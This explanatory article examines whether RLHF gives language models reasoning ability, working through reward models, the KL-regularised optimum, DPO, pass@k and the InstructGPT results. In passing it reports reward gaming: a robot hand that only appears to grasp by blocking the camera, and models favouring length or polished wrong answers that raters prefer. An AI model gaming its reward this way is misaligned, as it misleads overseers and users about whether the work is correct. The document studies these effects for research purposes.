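# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Reasoning Ability in Language Models

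## What human feedback training is, and three ways it might replace reasoning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT in 2022, and developers of leading chat models still use it as one of several training stages.

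Researchers designed RLHF for goals that people can recognise but struggle to specify, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. Reasoning differs because an answer to a problem with several steps can read well and still be wrong. The claim that human feedback substitutes for reasoning can therefore mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: the model only looks as if it reasons, raters have corrected its failures one kind at a time, or the model has gained the ability to reason.

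### From predicting text to answering questions

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer ends. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can yield a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary by changing how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer on every run. The model thus defines a probability distribution over answers, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy.

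This training does not make a model answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins with George W. Bush's name, then moves on to Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on a Llama 3.1 base, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The fact was available in both models, but later training changed what the model did with it.

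Developers usually begin that later training with supervised fine-tuning. They pair prompts with good answers written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those answers token by token. A base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals, as Lambert notes, whereas a fine-tuned one names Paris.

To collect preference data, paid raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the best one, rather than writing answers themselves as supervised fine-tuning requires. A network called the reward model is trained on these choices to predict, as a single number, how highly a rater would judge an answer that no rater has seen. During reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model being trained) generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of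 answer more likely. The training objective also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. Without a constraint like this, the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates.

Two features of this procedure matter for reasoning. The score normally covers the whole answer, so a sound step in a wrong solution earns no separate credit. The policy also learns from its own answers, so reinforcement learning cannot reward a solution that the policy never samples.

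### From a backflip to training in many stages

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set the pattern for human feedback training outside language, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train agents for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. In one test, they taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that came closer to a backflip. A network learned a reward from these choices, the robot trained to raise that reward, and the person kept comparing new clips as the robot improved. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the robot practised for about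 70 simulated hours. It also reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand for the same task and got a clumsier flip.

This experiment is the best reason to think that human feedback might create an ability. Hopper began by moving at random, so the comparisons led to a skill it did not already have. But the person supplied only the goal, and the robot found the movements by trial and error in a simulator. The goal was also easy to judge, because anyone can see within two seconds whether a robot is doing a backflip.

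The method did worse when behavior was harder to judge. On the Atari game Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are too confusing to evaluate. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In another test, the researchers gathered simulated comparisons only at the start of training. The learned reward then sometimes captured only part of the goal, so agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and rallies went on indefinitely.

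Researchers then applied the method to language models. According to Lambert, a 2019 paper called *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* established much of the vocabulary still in use, including the reward model and the KL term. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) then applied the cycle of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning to summaries of Reddit posts. Its starting policy was a language model that had already been fine-tuned and had many skills, whereas Hopper, in the 2017 work, started with none. This difference matters here as much as the change of task, because an improvement after feedback may come from skills the language model already had.

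OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained with human feedback, outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model that had only supervised training. Raters also preferred its summaries to the ones people had written. They tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models converged on the maximum length allowed. Because the study measured success by what raters preferred, it provides strong evidence that the training produced summaries people like, but rather weak evidence about anything else.

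In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT extended the recipe from summaries to instructions in general, and ChatGPT followed with small differences in data collection. Recipes have since grown longer. Tülu 3, from late 2024, was fine-tuned on about a million examples, then trained on about a million preference pairs, and then given a short round of reinforcement learning on some ten thousand prompts with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check of the answer. DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, relied mainly on such checks and used preference reward models only in the final stage. In 2026 several developers, beginning with Xiaomi, have trained separate specialist models for different domains, then used them as teachers for one final model.

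In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share for pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, fell from 67% to 7%, while the share for everything after it, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%. The estimate does not separate training on human preferences from training on automatic checks. A chat model of late 2026 that solves hard problems is therefore poor evidence about RLHF alone, because several other kinds of training could explain its success. Determining the effect of RLHF requires experiments that isolate the human feedback stage.

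### What counts as reasoning

Reasoning ability here means reliably solving problems that need several dependent steps and that the model did not see in training. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether anything like thought goes on inside the network, which no experiment discussed below could answer.

In one word problem, a bakery bakes 12 trays of 15 rolls. It sells two thirds of the rolls in the morning, packs the rest into bags of five and sells every bag for $3. How much do the bags bring in? The bakery bakes 180 rolls and sells 120 in the morning. The remaining 60 fill 12 bags, which bring in $36. Each step after the first uses an earlier result, so a mistake in any of the five steps normally makes the answer wrong.

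A model may know what two thirds means and what 12 times 15 is, and still fail at reasoning because it loses track of which rolls remain. Fluency and instruction-following are separate from both knowledge and reasoning. A fluent solution is grammatical, well ordered and pleasant to read, but it can still be wrong. A model follows instructions when it gives the total in dollars, or keeps to one line when the user asks for one. RLHF can improve fluency and instruction-following without correcting a wrong answer, so a test of reasoning has to check the answer.

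It also has to rule out memory. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 programming problems by hand because their training data came from GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many published exercises. Their model, Codex, had particular trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations, the kind of weakness the definition above is meant to identify.

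Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, went further and used artificial, non-standard systems of algebra designed not to occur in any training text. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Success on a chain is unlikely to come from recall, because the models had seen neither the rules nor the chains before the experiment. The training used automatic checks instead of human preferences, so the results do not transfer directly to RLHF, but the design separates reasoning from knowledge about as cleanly as any so far.

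### Elicitation, new ability and pass@k

Suppose a model fails the bakery problem before training and solves it afterwards. Training may have given the model a new ability or made it use an existing one more often. Researchers call the second possibility elicitation.

A single answer cannot distinguish the two, since a model that succeeds once in fifty tries will usually fail on a single try. Researchers usually use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw more than k answers, count the correct ones and calculate how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them. If a model writes ten answers to the bakery problem and two are right, its pass@1 is 20%. There are 120 ways to pick three answers out of ten, and 56 of them include neither correct answer, so the same model's pass@3 is 64 in 120, or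 about 53%.

On real problems the gap can be wide. Codex solved 28.8% of the hand-written problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. On one of them, a single try had a 0.005 chance of success. At that rate, a hundred tries would include a correct program about 39% of the time, and eight tries only about 4%. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) presents pass@k as a test of whether a correct line of reasoning exists among a model's possible outputs, but stops at k = 8 to save computing. A model that scores zero at eight tries may still have considerable ability that more tries would reveal.

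Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to judge a model's capability by what it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. A limit is needed because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to a vast range of strings, including correct solutions. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviour already within practical reach more reliable, and creation if it brings new behaviour within reach. In their view, a higher score is not enough to establish creation.

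Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make a compatible point about fine-tuning in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A model with a latent ability can look the same before training as a model without it, and training can raise accuracy in both. They suggest measuring how much information the training data had to put into the model, because a latent ability may need very little.

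Lambert has long favoured what he calls the elicitation theory, which holds that post-training extracts potential already in the base model. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. By Li and Liu's standard, this shows improvement but doesn't settle its source. Lambert now thinks the theory is likely to hold only for lighter training, not for the heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models.

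Wang and colleagues argue the opposite, using arithmetic. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it gets all five right 0.24% of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it gets all five right 16.8% of the time. They count a problem as beyond a model when its success rate is below about 2.3%, a threshold based on no successes in 128 tries, and as feasible when it succeeds in at least one try in eight. By these definitions, improving the model's existing skills has given it a new ability.

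The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how many answers are sampled. At 0.24% per try, a run of 128 answers would contain no correct one about three times in four, while a run of a thousand would contain at least one about nine times in ten, so the same model could be called incapable or capable depending on the length of the run. Treating the steps as independent is also a simplification, since an early misreading can spoil everything after it and a model sometimes corrects its own mistakes. Part of the disagreement over elicitation is therefore about how many tries to allow before deciding that a model lacks an ability. A claim that training created an ability means little until its author states how hard anyone looked for that ability before training.

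A model given many tries at a problem can get it right by luck. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 tries per problem, the model solved every one, which mostly shows that it could guess. The researchers propose counting the share of problems that a model gets right in at least some fixed proportion of its tries. On unfamiliar problems from five mathematical tasks, their starting model solved 14.9% at least a fifth of the time and only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. This stricter measure is closer to what users mean when they say a model can do something, and it is why the definition of reasoning ability includes the word "reliable". Pass@k is still useful for the narrower question of whether a model had an ability before training, as long as someone checks for guesses.

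### Three readings of the claim

Under what could be called the appearance reading, RLHF trains a model to write what raters take for reasoning without changing its chance of answering correctly. Evidence for this would be that raters choose the trained model's answers more often, but no more of them match the answer key on new multi-step problems. The summarisation work, where models became wordier because raters liked length, shows how this could happen. Higher checked accuracy on unseen problems would be close to decisive evidence against this reading for those problems.

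On the patching reading, accuracy rises because raters and the developers who direct them correct one kind of failure after another, but each correction helps little beyond the cases that prompted it. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued for a version of this view. An ordinary benchmark score cannot expose patching, because the benchmark may contain the same kinds of problem that people have already corrected. Altered problems are a better test. Patching becomes a more likely explanation if success drops sharply when an examiner adds a step or changes the story, and a less likely one if feedback on one kind of problem improves answers to kinds that no rater touched. With enough patches, users who ask common questions may never notice the difference, which is one reason user satisfaction is weak evidence of reasoning.

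The most ambitious claim is that human feedback gives a model reasoning ability it lacked (the ability reading). For this to be true, the trained model must reliably solve new multi-step problems, including kinds not covered by the feedback, and the starting model must fail on them even after many tries. If the starting model occasionally reaches sound solutions, elicitation explains the gain, and the ability reading fails for those problems, however useful the training was. Different readings might well fit the same model on different subjects.

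The bakery problem illustrates each possibility. Suppose that before RLHF the model tends to calculate bags for the 120 rolls the shop has already sold, and gets 24 bags and $72. If training has changed only the answer's appearance, the new answer has a friendly opening, numbered steps and a clearly marked total, which is still $72. A rater in a hurry could easily prefer it.

A patched model gives $36, because raters have repeatedly marked down answers that confuse what was sold with what was left. If the bakery instead gives half of the remaining rolls to its staff before packing the bags, the 30 rolls left fill six bags, and the correct total is $18. The patched model still gives $36, and its steps are laid out as neatly as before.

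A model that has the ability answers $36 and then $18, and also correctly solves a seven-step problem about a delivery van's fuel, even though it received no feedback on that kind of problem. To find out whether RLHF supplied the ability, an examiner would sample the starting model's answers to the same problems thousands of times. A few of those answers will be $36 by luck, since bakery totals tend to be small whole numbers, so the examiner has to read the steps as well as the total.

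## How human comparisons change what a model writes

A rater who compares two answers to the bakery problem records only which one is better. Training uses many thousands of these records to change the probability of everything the model might write. The mathematics is short enough to work by hand, and it shows when human comparisons make correct answers more common and when they make them rarer.

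### From choices to scores

Developers start from a statistical model of how people choose, usually the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a positive strength s and assumes that a judge picks answer A over answer B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). If A is three times as strong as B, the judge picks A with probability 3/4.

Networks more naturally output numbers that can be negative as well as positive, so Lambert rewrites each strength as exp(r), meaning the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. The number r is the answer's score, or reward. The formula becomes

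P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the better one 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing.

The model makes the strong assumption that all answers fall on one scale of quality and that disagreement between raters is noise. Suppose half the raters check the bakery's arithmetic and always choose the correct answer, while the other half always choose the answer with the better layout. Each answer wins half the time, so both get the same score, and the data don't record why the raters disagreed.

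To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number. They then train it on pairs in which a rater chose one answer and rejected the other, using the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 for a tie and to 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points below, so a confident mistake about the rater's choice produces a large loss. Minimizing the average loss makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. The formula contains no term for whether an answer is true. A correct answer gets a higher score only to the extent that raters chose correct answers or answers that resemble it.

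### The objective and its solution

The next stage adjusts the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from where it began. Take one prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the score. Training seeks the p that maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y)),

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the old one, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward.

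There are too many possible answers to list, so training estimates both sums from answers sampled from the policy and subtracts the KL penalty from each answer's score token by token. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy.

The best possible p can still be found on paper. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising something under a constraint. Here the constraint is that the probabilities sum to 1. Differentiating with respect to p(y) and setting the result to zero gives

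r(y) − β (log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ is the multiplier. Since β and λ are the same for every answer, this rearranges to log p(y) = log p₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer's optimal probability is therefore its old probability times exp(r(y)/β), divided by Z.

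Lambert derives the same formula in a way that also proves it is optimal. He rewrites the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and the distribution in the formula. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so any other p gives a lower value.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that a formula of the same form gives the smallest change to the model, measured by KL divergence, that achieves a chosen average reward. RLHF at its optimum therefore changes the model no more than its average reward requires, and sometimes the smallest change is to write more of something the model already wrote often.

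### Three answers to one problem

Suppose the starting model can give only three answers to the bakery problem. In 10% of cases it writes a bare "$36", which is correct. In 30% it writes a polished but wrong answer, with numbered steps that lead to $72. In the other 60% its answer is wrong and clumsy.

Suppose raters choose the polished answer over the correct one 73% of the time, and the correct one over the clumsy one 73% of the time. Scores of 2 for the polished answer, 1 for the correct one and 0 for the clumsy one fit these choices. With β = 1, the optimum multiplies the correct answer's starting probability of 0.1 by 2.72, the polished answer's 0.3 by 7.39 and the clumsy answer's 0.6 by 1. Dividing the products (0.27, 2.22 and 0.60) by their sum, 3.09, gives new probabilities of about 9% for the correct answer, 72% for the polished one and 19% for the clumsy one.

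Training raised the average score from 0.7 to 1.52, and the objective, which subtracts a KL penalty of 0.40, rose to 1.13. But correct answers became slightly less common, even though the correct answer's score of 1 was above the model's original average. At the optimum, an answer becomes more likely only if it scores above β log Z, which is 1.13 here.

Now suppose the raters had checked the total, so that the correct answer scores 2, the polished one 1 and the clumsy one 0. The same calculation gives about 34%, 38% and 28%. Correct answers are more than three times as common as before, but the model is still wrong about two times in three, because the polished wrong answer was more likely than the correct one before training. The table also shows the results when β is halved.

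| Answer | Before training | Polish scored highest, β = 1 | Polish scored highest, β = 0.5 | Correctness scored highest, β = 1 | Correctness scored highest, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 10% | 9% | 4% | 34% | 66% |
| Wrong, polished | 30% | 72% | 92% | 38% | 27% |
| Wrong, clumsy | 60% | 19% | 3% | 28% | 7% |

Lowering β amplifies whatever the raters preferred. It turns a modest improvement into a large one if they rewarded the correct total, but does more harm if they rewarded the layout.

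At β = 1, the new odds between two answers are the old odds multiplied by the odds that a rater prefers the first. The polished answer began three times as likely as the correct one, so raters would have to favour the correct one by more than three to one to make it the more likely of the two. If raters split evenly, as those who checked the arithmetic and those who liked the layout did above, the ratio stays at three to one no matter how many comparisons anyone collects.

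Unlike the model in the example, a real model can write an enormous number of different answers and doesn't store a separate probability for each. An update that favours one answer also changes the probability of others that share its wording or method, including answers to other prompts. The formula gives the result of ideal training for a given set of scores, but it can't be used to predict how what a model learns on one problem will carry over to the next.

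### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula differently, as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over possibilities, multiplies the probability of each by how well it fits new evidence, and rescales. They treat the old model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the trained model as an approximation of the updated distribution.

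The derivation treats the reward as the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. The bakery scores can be read the same way. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so we can subtract 2 from each, which gives the polished answer 0, the correct one −1 and the clumsy one −2. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, which can serve as the probabilities that each kind of answer passes an inspection. If an inspector reads a thousand answers from the old model and passes them at these rates, all 300 polished answers pass, along with about 37 of the 100 correct ones and 81 of the 600 clumsy ones. Of the 418 that pass, 72% are polished and wrong, the same share as before.

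On this view, the trained model writes what the original model would have written, filtered for human approval. The update reflects which answers people like, so it favors true answers only to the extent that people do. The filter also seems to limit what training can add, though whether it does so in practice is discussed later.

Korbak and colleagues use their argument mainly to explain the KL penalty. Without it, the objective is just the average score, which a policy maximises by producing the top-scoring answer every time. In the first bakery example, the policy would write the polished wrong answer 100% of the time. They stress that this collapse would happen even with ample sampling and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because the optimum would still put all its probability on the best answer, or on the few tied for best. In earlier experiments on translation, summarisation,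 dialogue and other tasks, training for reward alone had produced repetitive and less fluent text.

Variety in a model's answers is useful even when a maths problem needs only one answer, although Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for giving a single answer in tasks such as translation. The spread of answers shows how unsure the model is, and some methods sample many solutions and take the most common result. A model that always writes the same answer also has the same pass@100 as pass@1.

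With the penalty, complete collapse is no longer optimal, because eliminating an answer entirely raises the penalty by more than it raises the score. In the first example, writing only the polished answer would get the full score of 2 but a KL penalty of 1.20, for a net of 0.80, compared with 1.13 at the optimum. The penalty does not always preserve diversity, although Korbak and colleagues conclude that it explains how fine-tuned models keep their original fluency and variety. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* points out that a policy can satisfy the RLHF objective while concentrating on a narrow set of high-scoring answers, since the objective does not require it to cover all the acceptable ones, and reports that RLHF often produces a policy with little diversity.

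How concentrated a trained model's answers are depends on the reward scores and the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures concentration by the chance that two sampled answers are identical, and leaves open whether the optimum is more concentrated than the range of answers people would give. In the bakery example, two samples from the starting model match 46% of the time. Training that favours polish raises this to 56%. Training that favours correctness lowers it to 34%, making the answers more varied, because the reward brings the probability of a rare answer closer to those of the common ones.

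Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning. Maximising reward without the KL term ruins the model, they say, whereas other methods that pull a model towards a target distribution without maximising reward work well. The equivalence they prove is solid, but it concerns the target, and methods with the same target can still differ in efficiency and reliability. They also admit that their account is incomplete. It doesn't explain why, in Anthropic's experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and it gives developers little help in choosing settings such as β.

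### Direct preference optimisation

If the formula already says how scores and probabilities correspond, a developer might skip the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does this, and the method it introduced, DPO, became popular because it replaces what its abstract describes as a complex and often unstable procedure. The trick is to solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z.

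Z is impossible to compute for a real model, since it sums over every answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B becomes

σ(β log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − β log(p(B) / p₀(B))).

This contains only the probabilities that the old and new models give to the two answers. Putting it into the reward model's loss produces a loss for the policy itself. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. The loss uses the starting model as a reference, which serves the purpose of the KL penalty.

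The bakery example confirms the algebra. When raters favoured polish, the polished answer's probability rose by a factor of 2.39 and the correct answer's fell to 0.88 of its former value. The ratio of those two factors is 2.72, and its natural logarithm is 1, the gap between the two answers' scores. The old and new probabilities are therefore enough to work out how the raters chose.

DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimal policy if the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is enough data. In practice they can produce different policies, because DPO normally learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, whereas reinforcement learning scores the policy's own latest answers. In several controlled comparisons that Lambert reviews, DPO performed slightly worse, though Lambert thinks the data matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

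DPO has another weakness that affects correctness. Its loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose a rater preferred the correct bakery answer to the clumsy one. If the correct answer's probability drops from 10% to 9% and the clumsy answer's from 60% to 19%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, even though a wrong answer that the rater never saw rises from 30% to 72%. Researchers call this preference displacement. Lambert reports that its practical effect is poorly understood, but considers it one possible reason why methods that keep sampling from the current model do better.

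### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the standard example of the full method. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The test measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers' rankings and how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts.

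The contractors supplied written demonstrations of a good answer for about 13,000 training prompts, and the researchers used these for supervised fine-tuning. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings yielded far more comparisons than prompts. When the researchers shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each prompt in the same training step. For reinforcement learning, they used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

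Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models. In the comparison set, 46% of prompts asked for generated text such as a story, 11% for brainstorming and about 15% for answers to questions. No category covered mathematics or multi-step problems, and code made up a tiny part of the data. The researchers also generally told contractors to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. This was sensible for data quality, but it made hard technical answers the least likely to be judged.

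Contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If they judged independently, the best any reward model could do at predicting a single contractor's choices is about 84% if every pair was equally hard, and about 73% if all the disagreement came from pairs where contractors chose at random. In a test that divided the contractors into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of the groups they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The reward models had evidently learned preferences that the contractors shared, not just individual quirks. Whether those shared preferences included one for correct answers depends on the contractors' instructions, which put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when they labelled the training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations.

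For reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02, and in the main version they also kept training on ordinary text to offset losses on public benchmarks. Such a small β makes the theoretical optimum extreme. If raters prefer an answer to its rival only 55% of the time, the optimum multiplies its odds against that rival by more than 20,000. The run used 256,000 sampled answers, and there is no reason to think it reached that optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to where a real run stops.

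Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the test prompts came from customers whose prompts weren't used in training. These two checks rule out the possibility that the model had merely learned what 40 people liked on familiar requests.

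Much of the gain, however, was available without any training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text, with examples, that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. With the better text in front of every prompt, GPT-3 lost 71% of comparisons to InstructGPT, down from 85%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this narrows the gap from 1.73 points to 0.90, or by about half. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters and can only bring out abilities the model already has, so at least that half of the improvement is elicitation.

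These win rates measure how well answers suit their readers: whether the model attempts the right task, keeps to a requested length and sounds like a customer assistant. Contractors rated InstructGPT higher on all three. But a model could win 85% of comparisons on stories and brainstorming lists with no change in its chance of solving the bakery problem.

The results on truthfulness come closer to a check against facts. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a supplied article, contractors marked invented content in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. This gain in accuracy is important for users. Human feedback is well suited to these tasks because the contractor can look for each claim in the article. Staying faithful to a source mostly means leaving out claims it doesn't support, which seldom requires a chain of dependent steps.

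The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are less clear. Ouyang and colleagues report in their summary that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but their detailed results describe the improvements as small though significant, and the smallest of their main models did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt allowed the reply "I have no comment", InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers. Such answers are better than confident falsehoods, but they show that a truthfulness score can rise without any gain in the model's knowledge.

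Some of InstructGPT's remaining mistakes can be traced to its raters. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the outcome depended on too many factors to predict, and listed several. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, so the reward model learned to score hedging highly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model gave a well-organised paragraph of theories, attributed some to experts, and only then noted that there was no hard evidence. The researchers attribute this mistake to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, and they expected that deliberately collecting such prompts would greatly reduce the problem. This remedy fits the patching reading because it repairs one kind of failure by gathering feedback on that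 kind.

InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. In one example, the researchers showed it a short program and asked what a list in the code was for. It answered directly, but its explanation was not quite correct. GPT-3, given the same prompt, wrote four multiple-choice options and picked none of them, though it answered the question in about half of repeated tries.

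## Why developers pay for human judgement, and whether it hides missing reasoning

OpenAI paid people to judge InstructGPT's answers, although few of the prompts were problems with a checkable solution. A developer might pay for such judgements for two reasons. The goal may be something nobody can write as a formula, so only a person can tell whether an answer meets it, or the model may do the task badly, so people have to correct it. The reasons are easy to confuse because people mark answers in both cases, but human judgement can hide missing reasoning only if the model does the task badly.

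### A summary, a joke, a proof and a medical answer

We can separate the reasons for paying people by imagining that the model becomes as skilled at the task as the best human. If the developer would still have to ask people which answers they want, the developer was paying because the goal was hard to write down. If the developer could stop paying, people had been making up for the model's lack of skill.

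Developers pay people to judge summaries of news articles mainly because nobody has a formula for a good summary. A program can count the words a summary shares with one written by a person, but a summary that drops a single "not" shares almost every word and reverses the meaning. Even a model as skilled as a good editor would need to learn whether readers want two sentences or ten, and which details they want included.

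Jokes are the clearest example. Whether a joke is funny depends on the audience, so even a brilliant comic has to try out new material on people. A model may also be bad at jokes, but improving it wouldn't remove the need to ask people.

Proofs are nearly the opposite case. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so deciding whether it is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A developer who hires mathematicians to write such proofs is buying a skill that the model lacks. A proof in ordinary English needs an expert reader, but the expert applies an existing standard. People still have to judge whether a proof is clear and whether the theorem was worth proving.

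Both reasons apply to a medical answer. Suppose a parent asks how much of a fever medicine to give a small child. A program could check the dose against the child's weight and published guidance, but deciding how strongly to urge a visit to the doctor, and how to say so to a frightened parent, takes judgement. A rater without medical training can assess the reassurance but may miss a dose ten times too high. Feedback from such raters could improve how the model reassures parents without improving how it calculates doses.

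InstructGPT's developers relied on human judgement mainly because they had no formula for scoring the answers they wanted. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the prompts in the comparison data, while closed question answering, where the answer is in a text that the user supplies, made up only 2.6%. Ouyang and colleagues note that public datasets have the opposite emphasis because their makers favour tasks that a program can score.

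The researchers also tried fine-tuning GPT-3 on public data instead, using about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections of public datasets with instructions added. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Training on comparisons doesn't fully explain this advantage, because a GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' written demonstrations also did slightly better than either model. The choice of prompts probably mattered a good deal, since the public collections contained little of what customers asked for.

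Training with human feedback also took little computing. For the largest model, the supervised and reinforcement learning runs together used less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, for their customers' prompts, the method improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger. This gives developers a reason to use human feedback even if they don't suspect a gap in the model's reasoning.

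### What the money buys

Developers buy four main kinds of work, which differ in how much of a person's reasoning reaches the model. For the bakery problem, a comparison records only that a rater preferred the $36 answer to the $72 one. A demonstration contains all five steps. A rubric, a written list of marking criteria, might give one point for noticing that 60 rolls remain and another for the right total. A practice task consists of the question and a way to check the answer, so the model has to find the steps itself. If people's reasoning gets into a model, demonstrations are the obvious route and comparisons a poor one.

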